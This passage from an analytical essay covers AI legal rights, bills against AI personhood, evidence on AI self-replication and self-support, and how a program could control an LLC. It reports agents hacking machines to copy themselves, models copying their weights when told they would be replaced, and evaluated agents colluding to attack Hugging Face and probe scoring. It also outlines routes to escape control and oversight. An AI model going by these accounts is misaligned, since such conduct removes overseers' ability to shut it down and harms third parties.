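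Other writers object that comparative advantage does not show that trading is better than killing the other party and taking its goods. *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading only with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that European settlers could profit from trading with Native Americans but might profit even more by taking their land. Relative strength also changes, so a group that respects its neighbours' property now may not do so later.

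This criticism refutes the claim that comparative advantage guarantees peace. Salib and Goldstein do not make that claim, because their model compares the value of trade with the value of an attack. The history of North America is still evidence against their proposal. Colonists and Native Americans traded furs for generations, but the colonists took the land once the colonists were strong enough.

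Giving AI systems rights also poses a commercial problem. The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) raises the question of whether companies could profitably make AI systems that have rights. A company that spends $1 billion on training a system expects to sell the system's work. If the system kept its own earnings, the company would need a claim on them, perhaps through a loan. A system with that much debt might have little more freedom than one the company owned.

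### If a machine can be harmed

The moral argument concerns whether AI systems could be moral patients, meaning beings that can be wronged, such as a baby or a dog. As Salib and Goldstein explain, some philosophers think that having experiences is enough to make something a moral patient, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. On another view, having goals that others can frustrate is enough, so an AI agent might qualify without feeling anything. Scientists also disagree about what consciousness requires. Some theories tie it to the way information flows through a mind, which a computer might imitate, and others tie it to a living brain or body.

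In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, so the survey shows uncertainty among informed people rather than a reliable probability.

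If some future AI system could suffer, a law denying it legal standing might wrong it. The legislature could repeal the law, but the system could neither vote nor sue for repeal, so it would depend on people to act for it. Even with such a law in place, a state could forbid cruelty to AI systems without making them legal persons, just as American law treats dogs as property but makes cruelty to them a crime.

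Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would pay much for such protection, and point out that the law allows factory farms to mistreat animals. They argue that property and contract rights would protect an AI system's welfare better, because the system may know better than people do what is good for it. This is plausible for a system that can negotiate, but one that could suffer but couldn't negotiate would gain nothing from a right to make contracts.

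The United States Supreme Court has called reproduction one of the basic civil rights of man. But people can want children very deeply, while a machine might not care whether anyone copied it, in which case a ban on self-replication would take away nothing it valued. Moral concern for AI systems might even favour stricter limits on copying by owners, because making a million copies of a system that suffered would multiply the suffering by a million.

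Temporary helpers are the hardest case for legal rights, although a law concerned only with control could safely exempt them. If each helper were a moral patient, shutting it down at the end of its task might be like killing it, or it might be more like ending one of many conversations with the same individual. There is no settled theory for deciding which, and companies would need an answer before they could run ordinary services.

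Owning a being that has interests of its own invites comparison with slavery. Some philosophers defend building artificial persons that want to serve, since serving would give them what they want. Others object that designing a person to be servile wrongs it. Moral standing would not rule out human responsibility for what a machine does. Parents are responsible for young children without owning them, and a guardian can manage a child's money for the child's benefit. A state could therefore stop treating an agent as property but keep a rule that made a named human answer for the damage it causes.

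### Bryson's reply

Joanna Bryson accepts that people could build machines to which they would have moral obligations, but argues that they should not. In her view, people decide a machine's proper moral status rather than discovering it as a scientist discovers a fact, because they design both the machine and the moral rules that apply to it. They can build machines that do not suffer, crave status or fear extinction, and they can keep backups. Machines already play chess and wash clothes without such feelings. Building a machine that could suffer would create a victim for no good reason. The machine would also compete with people for resources, and manufacturers might try to blame it for their own decisions.

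Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, explain why people may feel obligations to machines. People care most about those with whom they identify. They have come to define humanity by language and reason to set themselves apart from other animals, so a machine that uses language seems human to them. On this account, sympathy for a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot has interests. Bryson and Kime accept that it might be wrong to destroy a machine that preserved part of human culture, but for the same reason that it would be wrong to burn books.

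Bryson's rule is a good one for machines that nobody has built yet, but it doesn't settle what people would owe a machine that somebody built anyway. A child has rights even if its parents should not have had it, and a similar argument might apply to a machine that could suffer.

Builders may also be unable to tell whether they have followed the rule. According to The Regulatory Review, Anthropic's researchers reported in April 2026 that one of the company's models contained emotion-like representations that influenced its behaviour, but they cautioned that this did not show whether the model felt anything. Such representations emerge in training, without engineers designing each one. Bryson could reply that companies still choose whether to train and sell such models.

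Her position is closer to Salib and Goldstein's than it first appears. She is persuaded by the argument that treating machines as responsible agents might someday be the simplest way to control a very complex and opaque intelligence, but she thinks nobody has shown that it will be necessary. Salib and Goldstein say that a law against creating dangerous misaligned systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they doubt that it is, so they propose giving AI systems rights instead.

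Rost reports that Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, also cites the doctrine that humans bear God's image to explain why he is confident that machines will never have inner experiences. The doctrine may explain why a believer reserves moral agency or personhood for humans, but it does not show that a machine cannot feel. Many people who accept it believe that animals feel pain without bearing God's image. Unlike Bryson's argument, Claggett's does not depend on how engineers build the machine, so no discovery about AI could count against it.

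### Declaring machines nonsentient

Ohio's bill would deny AI systems personhood and declare that they are not conscious, and Missouri's would classify them as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. The laws in Idaho and Utah deny personhood without making any finding about consciousness. Rost criticises all four measures for settling an open scientific question, but that objection applies much more to the Ohio and Missouri bills than to the Idaho and Utah laws.

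Whether an AI system can feel is a factual question that legislators don't have to answer before deciding whether it can own a bank account. Companies are legal persons even though they have no feelings, and dogs can suffer but cannot own property. A legislature can therefore refuse to make AI systems legal persons because it wants people to pay for the damage their machines do, and leave the question of consciousness to scientists. Even if a system were proved conscious, the legislature would not have to give it every right that a person has.

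A court might read the declarations as legal fictions. The law, for example, treats an adopted child as the child of its new parents for many purposes, regardless of biology. On that reading, the declaration would add little to a bill that already denied personhood. But if Missouri later extended its cruelty laws to anything that can feel, a court would have to decide whether the declaration still excluded AI systems.

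Rost worries that the declarations of nonsentience could also discourage research. He compares them with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the federal Centers for Disease Control from using certain money to promote gun control. Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun injury research the year before. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. Rost admits that the comparison is imperfect because the AI bills do not restrict research funding. A declaration might still give a cautious state university a reason to avoid studying AI sentience.

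Some of the measures began with issues other than AI. Rost traces Washington's bill to a dispute about a river. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and three months later Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman things. The bill covers AI because AI is on the list of exclusions it shares with Utah's law. Legislators can support such a bill to stop lawsuits on behalf of rivers without deciding whether a computer can feel.

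Claims that machines are conscious can serve commercial interests too. Rost notes that companies might cite a system's moral status to resist regulation. For example, a developer could argue that officials must not switch off a dangerous model because it would suffer. Legislators can address this by allowing officials to shut down a dangerous system whatever its moral status, just as the police may shoot a dog that is attacking someone even if the dog can feel pain.

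## How close machines are to copying and supporting themselves

The proposed restrictions address a present danger for some abilities and a distant one for others. In laboratory tests, AI agents have already broken into weakly protected computers and installed working copies of themselves there. But nobody has published good evidence that an agent can earn enough to cover its own costs for long, and people still supply most of the parts for every known robot that helps to build robots. To escape human control permanently, a program would have to get money to buy computing power, or steal that power, then copy itself and keep the copies running while people tried to remove them. A robot would also have to make parts and assemble them.

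### Tests of separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, measures several of these abilities with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include passing the identity checks that financial firms require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tests for which AISI has published a trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

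AISI does not name those models, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 tests when it had ten attempts at each task, citing an earlier result. This scoring is generous because a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A real bank might block an agent long before its tenth attempt at an identity check.

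AISI warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

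Success at separate steps can also make the whole sequence look easier than it is. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. An agent that could retry failed steps without getting caught would do better. Only a test of the whole sequence can show how often an agent would complete it.

### Copying from start to finish

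In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first well-known claim of complete self-replication. They reported that agents made separate working copies of themselves in 50% of trials when running on a freely available model from Meta, and in 90% when running on one from Alibaba. In later work that Air and colleagues cite, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70% of the time.

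Critics found the claim less dramatic than it sounded. The researchers had given the agents access to the machine where the copy would run, so the agents did not have to rent or break into one. Most of the remaining work was routine, such as copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. The researchers also ran only a small number of trials.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might let AI systems escape control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They based this rating on only two studies. The Fudan study provided weak evidence that models can replicate, and RepliBench provided weak evidence against this.

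The two studies are easier to reconcile than the rating suggests. The Fudan team tested whether an agent could copy itself onto a machine it could already use, while RepliBench also tests whether an agent could get hold of such a machine. A model could easily manage the copying but fail to obtain a machine. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the more demanding tests of 2026.

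Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, published a test of self-replication in May 2026. Their AI agents had to break into another computer, install a model there and get it to answer requests.

| Model | What it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another company's open model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
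| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another company's open model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another company's open model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another company's open model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another company's open model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
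| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures its ability to break in and set up another model, not to copy itself. Claude and GPT are closed models and could not copy their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Alibaba's open Qwen model instead. AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds for this task, an open model could match Opus 4.6 between June and October 2026.

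The right way to count refusals depends on who is using the model. AISI notes that someone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so the figures that exclude refusals are a better guide to what a criminal could do. Refusals provide some protection when the model is closed and its developer controls it, as with GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

Some of the copies made further copies. With the largest Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third. In a separate run, the researchers gave a single instruction to a smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. Successive copies reached machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. That run shows such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. At a success rate of 6%, an agent would need about 17 attempts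 for each copy. The population would grow only if most agents could make that many attempts before somebody removed them.

The targets were also easy to break into, because the researchers had planted one simple weakness in each and there were no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The copies in this test also needed costly data-centre chips, which most computers lack.

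Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Palisade's test supports the narrower claim that an open model can copy itself between badly protected machines with suitable chips. Outside experts worried less about a model escaping human control than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

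### Worms that carry a model

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a scenario closer to criminal use. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Older worms repeat the same few attacks, but this one used an open model to work out a new attack for each machine. It ran the model on computers it had already taken over, so it didn't depend on an account that a company could close.

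*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 seven-day experiments in which a worm that used an AI model copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on an isolated network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also used published security warnings to exploit three weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended.

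This is better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can survive countermeasures. The researchers built the network to be vulnerable and did not try to make the worm stealthy. Ordinary defences, such as installing security updates, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords, would still block the routes it used to spread.

Data-centre chips might matter less if a worm could use cheap household devices. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported two experiments on this possibility (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In one, they split a small open model from Google across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but it ran slowly across all of them. Together the boxes make a cheap computer at about $825, but the model would stop if too many went offline.

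The other experiment tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them. But when they left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Anthropic estimated from recent trends that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

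Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. His first two points mean that the experiment did not test whether a model would spread by itself. They are less reassuring about criminals, who would also launch a worm and tell it to spread. The missing passwords made the task easier, but many real devices are almost as exposed. In 2016, the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, largely by trying factory-set passwords.

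According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also complained that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, switching off that model would have stopped the spread. Anthropic warned of a small model running on household devices and spreading from them unaided, which neither experiment showed. Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026 is easy to check, since anyone can repeat the test with newer models.

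### Acting without instructions

In all these 2026 tests of complete copying, researchers told the agents to copy themselves. AISI's report found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The evidence is less clear for models under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and faced operational problems. They also cite a 2024 study in which some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes similar tests. In one, an agent has to spread a heavy workload across machines, and in another, an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

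An agent that copies itself to handle more work may be working as intended. Copying is a serious concern when the agent ignores a limit on copies or hides them. This distinction matters to lawmakers because a ban aimed at criminals is worth having even if no model ever copies itself without being told to, but the case for requiring ordinary companies to guard against accidental copying depends on whether such accidents happen.

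The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that agents can act together outside their authority. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored.

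The incident is more worrying than any of the laboratory tests in one respect, because the target was a real company rather than a practice network. It was also hard to trace. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. But the incident is not an example of self-replication or self-support, because OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for their computers.

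Leading companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Success rates in the tests were rising over the same period, so supporters of legal limits can reasonably argue that voluntary rules have moved in the wrong direction.

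### Stages of self-support

An agent that pays its bills from its own income needs no stolen computers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four stages on the way to an agent that can support itself and survive without human help:

- Stage 1: The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a person supplies its accounts and money. Closing the accounts stops it.
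- Stage 2: The agent controls its own funds and covers its costs. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- Stage 3: The agent pays for copies on other hosts, so closing one account no longer stops it.
- Stage 4: The agent also changes its own strategies and code when prices, rules or defences change.

The test for stage 2 is whether expected income over some period at least equals the agent's total costs:

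E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(failures)

Here E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs are for running the model, using outside services, renting servers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. Stage 3 requires new copies to start faster than people remove old ones.

Many commercial agents have reached stage 1. The evidence for stage 2 is thin, mainly because researchers have seldom measured income and costs together. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark does so. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and game development. A leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard.

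An agent that completes one job in 40, at $200 per completed job, earns an average of $5 per attempt, so it makes a profit only if an attempt costs less than $5. Few customers would keep hiring a freelancer who failed 39 times out of 40. The one-in-40 result predates the strongest models of 2026, however, and an agent could support itself by doing one simple task cheaply, without being good at every kind of work.

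Qu and colleagues also mention a developer who said that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or around ten cents a post. They cite a developer's figure of roughly $1 an hour for running one recent model. At that price, a week of continuous operation costs $168, which would leave $32 for other expenses. But the two figures come from different systems, and the income is one person's unaudited claim. The example suggests that an agent could break even in a good week, though it could lose that income if websites or advertisers objected to the posts.

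Anthropic made a more careful measurement in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model set prices and ordered stock while people did the physical work. It sold some items for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reported better results later that year with newer models and tools. We can't predict from one office shop how agents would do elsewhere, but its accounts are more useful than a list of impressive tasks because they include the model's mistakes.

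Agents can become rich without doing useful work. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a millionaire on paper after people speculated in a digital coin it had promoted. Qu and colleagues regard such agents as fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually a new coin. Even so, one lucky agent with a fortune that size could pay for years of computing power. Financial tools are also becoming easier for agents to use. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial services and found that a growing share of new ones let an agent make transactions as well as read data.

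Nobody has demonstrated stage 3 as Qu and colleagues define it. An agent would have to earn money from customers, rent another server with its profits and start a copy that did the same. Projects such as Spore.fun let agents with cryptocurrency wallets reproduce and compete, but they too depend mostly on selling coins. Researchers have shown copying and earning separately, but have not tested whether copies can appear faster than hosting firms remove them.

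A criminal agent could skip stage 2. Guan and colleagues built a worm that did so by running on stolen computing power. The present danger from self-replicating agents therefore comes mainly from theft, which limits on income would not prevent.

Stage 4 is further away. Qu and colleagues say that agents that change their own instructions or code can lose abilities, and that small errors build up over long tasks. The notes that helped later copies in Anthropic's experiment are a modest form of adaptation, but the experiment did not test whether such gains would last for months while people tried to stop the agent.

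Qu and colleagues still call self-supporting agents a near-term possibility, because the necessary pieces exist and costs are falling. They expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer, since that gives the developer a reason to build them. If they are right, the first such agents will usually have a human beneficiary, and an attribution rule could make that person responsible. Agents with wholly independent wallets would be harder to trace, but their developers would gain less from releasing them.

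### Robots that build robots

Physical self-replication is much further off. Some makers of humanoid robots plan to use robots to build robots, as Fanuc has long done. In 2025, the American company Figure said that its humanoids would help assemble others at its factory, and its competitor Apptronik announced a similar plan with the manufacturer Jabil. Like Fanuc's, these factories would still depend on people for components and orders, so the robots would be automating one part of a supply chain, not reproducing themselves.

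In 2005, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a very simple case of physical self-replication with a small tower of robotic cubes that picked up more cubes and stacked them into an identical tower. The tower could not make any of its parts. Each cube came with a motor and electronics, and people placed the cubes within reach. A robot in a warehouse full of finished components might do something similar today.

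NASA's lunar factory study faced the problem of closure, the gap between assembling parts and making them, in 1980. A later proposal, described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes about AI research, would send between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment to the Moon. The first machines could not fully reproduce themselves, but later ones would gradually make more of their own parts. Compared with the larger shipment, the smaller one would produce an industry about a hundredth of the size, and its benefits would arrive about eight years later. Clark estimated launch costs of between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion, but nobody has built even the first stage.

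Xenobots, which are tiny clumps of living frog cells, are what people most often mistake for self-replicating robots. In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots swimming in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimming clumps. Ordinary round clumps could do this for at most two generations. An AI program then searched for better shapes and found a C shape that extended the process to as many as four generations.

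The xenobot experiments showed that living machines can reproduce by gathering material instead of growing and dividing, but not that they can keep reproducing outside the lab. Researchers had to supply loose cells for each generation, and the xenobots could survive only in suitable water. C-shaped parents reproduced better, but their offspring were round. Because the offspring did not inherit that shape, better reproducers could not become more common over the generations, though they could in a population of software agents.

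### What would settle the question

Most of the remaining disputes concern facts that researchers could establish with the right measurements.

| Ability | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Earning money | Independent accounts for several agents over a year, in which payments from customers cover every cost without gifts, coin speculation or unpaid human help |
| Obtaining computing power | An agent that pays an ordinary hosting firm from its own income and passes the firm's checks without using a person's identity |
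| Copying | An open model that copies its own weights between normally protected machines, with no planted weaknesses, and whose copies do the same |
| Persisting unnoticed | Copies that survive for months while a skilled security team with normal monitoring looks for them |
| Copying without instructions | A model that makes lasting copies during an unrelated task, with no hint from researchers that it should |
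| Making robot parts | A factory whose records show that it makes nearly all its parts, including motors and electronics, from raw materials |
| Assembling robots | A robot that assembles a working copy from ordinary components, after which the copy assembles another |

Lawmakers would learn more from the test if the agent succeeded than if it failed. Survival for three months against a security team would show that agents can persist. If the agent lasted only an hour, researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved, because a better model might succeed a year later.

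The tests for robots and for earnings carry little risk, because people can watch the factory or audit the accounts. Persistence is much harder to study. A closed network never fully resembles the internet, but no responsible researcher would release a self-copying agent there to see whether anyone could remove it. Uuk and colleagues accept that fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to collect responsibly. The first conclusive evidence that an agent can survive removal may therefore come from a real outbreak.

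## Whether the restrictions could be enforced

A ban on machine ownership can be enforced only if a court, bank or official can tell that a machine is in control. Company law makes this difficult, because a company owns things in its own name, and its public filings need not mention a program that makes all its decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American statutes already allow a company with no humans in it.

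### The company without members

An American limited liability company (LLC) has owners, called members, and an operating agreement, which is a private contract about how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps that would leave a program in charge:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
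3. The founder transfers to the company the program's hardware and any intellectual property rights over the program.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company can still buy a house, sign a contract or sue, and the program decides when it does, though the program never becomes a legal person. The program can be as simple as a broker of cloud storage. But a company that ignores a lawsuit will lose by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to answer any claims.

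Most of the dispute concerns the founder's departure. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noticed that this rule is not on the Act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change. An agreement could therefore let the company continue without members indefinitely. He acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight.

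The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not tolerate such a company. As Bayern recounts the argument, New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's statute lets a company survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for adding them. Even a dissolved company can spend years winding up its affairs and can sue during that time.

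Bayern's argument about the text is stronger than Scherer's, but Scherer may still be right about what judges would do. The provisions on companies without members exist largely for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. They show that the drafters accepted a gap before the first owner arrives, but not that anyone meant to allow a company that would never have an owner again.

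A court might also face the question too late to do much about it. Bayern imagines a robot's company that buys a house for $350,000. The neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what claim they could bring, or whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. A founder who feared that a court would require an LLC to have members could also form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and leave both. Each would then have a member, though not a human one. Delaware's corporation statute stops companies from voting shares in this circular way, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

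In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, and that a program could hide behind a company's identity. LoPucki attributed the danger to four features of company law: programs can lawfully control most kinds of company, companies can move easily between jurisdictions, governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter, and jurisdictions compete for registrations.

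The prediction about crime is plausible for fraud and money laundering, which need accounts and contracts. It fits computer worms less well, because a worm that runs on stolen computing power does not need a company. LoPucki's *Algorithmic entities* (2018) also overstated the agreement among legal scholars. It claimed a consensus that anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company, although Scherer had been publishing objections since 2017.

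### Whether Ohio's wording would close the gap

Ohio's House Bill 469 would apply to the simplest version of Bayern's company but would have little effect on it. Under the Ohio General Assembly's text, an AI system may not "serve as" a manager or in a similar role in any legal entity. A program that makes every decision under an operating agreement arguably does so, even if nobody formally appointed it. The bill would void the appointment but would not dissolve the company or put a human in charge, so the company would still own the house but nobody could lawfully run it.

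The bill's attribution rule is circular when applied to this company. It assigns an AI system's assets to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system, and its definition of "person" includes any entity with legal personhood. Once the founder has transferred the program, the company operates it. A court could therefore attribute the house to the company, which already owned it.

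The founder would find it harder to escape liability for damage, because the bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who "creates" or "deploys" an AI system. A founder who wrote the program might remain liable for years, but one who only bought it could argue that the company was now deploying it. The clause on piercing the corporate veil would not help a victim, since this company has no parent or shareholders to hold liable.

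Legislators could close the gap by requiring every company to have at least one human with the power to change the operating agreement and switch the program off, even if that power runs through other companies. No agreement should be able to waive the requirement. If nobody held this power for more than 90 days, a court would close the company, pay its creditors and return the rest to the founder. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions his method depends on. Such a reform would deal with founders who follow the steps openly, but not with those who find a human to stand in.

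### People who lend their names

A founder who can find a willing figurehead doesn't need a company without members to put a program in control. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small sum each, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no on everything, the other 980 can never overrule the program. The founder could get much the same result with four friends who agree not to interfere, or by inventing a member.

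Officials would struggle to notice a company run by an AI agent. US states generally ask a new LLC for little more than its name, its address and somebody to receive court papers, and the operating agreement stays private. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report their real owners. Britain, by contrast, began verifying the identity of company directors later that year. Such a check would expose an invented member but would miss a real director who signs whatever a program recommends.

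However, the law can make figureheads more expensive. Suppose a student accepts $500 a year to be the registered manager of a company that an agent runs, and the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $30,000 of damage. If the student is personally liable, she would owe an average of $1,500 a year, so she should refuse. Somebody with no savings might accept anyway. Compulsory insurance would work better in that case, because the insurer would risk its own money and so have a reason to ask who really makes the decisions.

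### When the machine holds the key

A program can hold money in a digital wallet without a company or a figurehead, because a system such as Bitcoin has no bank that asks for the account holder's name. Bayern pointed out in 2014 that a program could charge customers bitcoins to store their data and use the income to rent its own computers. It could also run vending machines by paying people to restock them.

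A rule that voids the program's title to this money would not take the money out of its control. In the Ohio example, the programmer would legally own the bookkeeping agent's $9,000, but the agent could still spend all of it. The rule would affect the agent only when it needed a public record or a court. If the agent tried to buy a plot of land, the land registry would refuse to record it as the owner. If a supplier took its money and delivered nothing, the agent could not sue. But it could rent a server from a firm that accepts cryptocurrency and does not check who its customers are, because neither side would need a court or a public record to complete the deal.

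A court can sometimes reach the agent's money through the company that issues the currency. The agent's customers paid in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and the issuers of the main coins of this type can freeze them. The federal GENIUS Act of 2025 will require American issuers to be able to obey orders to do so. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a court would need the key that controls the coins. Bayern suggests seizing it from the computer on which the program runs, which works only if the police can find the computer before the program, or a copy of it, moves the money. In 2020 the federal government brought a forfeiture case in which the defendant was about 69,000 bitcoins. It obtained them because the hacker who held the keys had agreed to surrender the coins.

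That case points to a flaw in Ohio's bill. Bayern saw no reason why victims should not sue an ownerless program itself if a court could seize its keys, but the bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, a post against the bill, objects that it is dangerous to deny AI systems both personhood and liability at once. The objection is strong only when nobody can find the programmer, who would otherwise have to pay. Victims would then have no one to sue, even if the program's wallet held money. Legislators could fix this without making the agent a person by letting victims claim against the wallet itself, much as they can against a ship.

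### A ban in one state and a charter in another

American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to questions about how it governs itself. If Virginia allowed an LLC without members, an Ohio court would normally accept that the company existed and that its operating agreement was valid. Bayern therefore says that his method needs to work in only one state. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he adds that such companies would be very hard to prevent because there are so many jurisdictions and possible methods.

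The rule covers only a company's internal affairs, so Ohio could still control what the company does in Ohio. For example, it could require any company that wants to own land there to name a human controller and carry insurance. Ohio's bill instead regulates internal affairs by banning AI managers in any "legal entity". If Delaware allows AI managers, this could lead to a dispute over whether the ban can apply to a Delaware company.

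The conflict can arise within a single state. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* lists Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming among the states with special company forms for organisations that run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. Utah, for one, also has a law against AI personhood. The two laws don't formally contradict each other, because the legal person is the company rather than the software. But someone could comply with both and still have a program control property.

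These forms still assume that people are involved. *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, a page by the Institute for Autonomous Companies, which advocates AI-run companies, acknowledges that a human has to sign the formation papers and that Wyoming's 2021 law assumes the voters are human. That assumption about voters is not a requirement, however, and votes in such a company may belong to whoever holds its digital tokens. A wallet does not reveal whether its holder is a person.

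Foreign charters would further complicate enforcement. If Argentina created companies with no shareholders, as President Milei has proposed, one of them could become the only member of an American LLC and so satisfy a rule that every LLC must have a member. A foreign charter would help less in some European countries, which, subject to treaties, govern companies from outside the European Union by the law of the place where they are really managed. If a program managed the company, a judge would have to decide where it did so, and the program might move between data centres from week to week.

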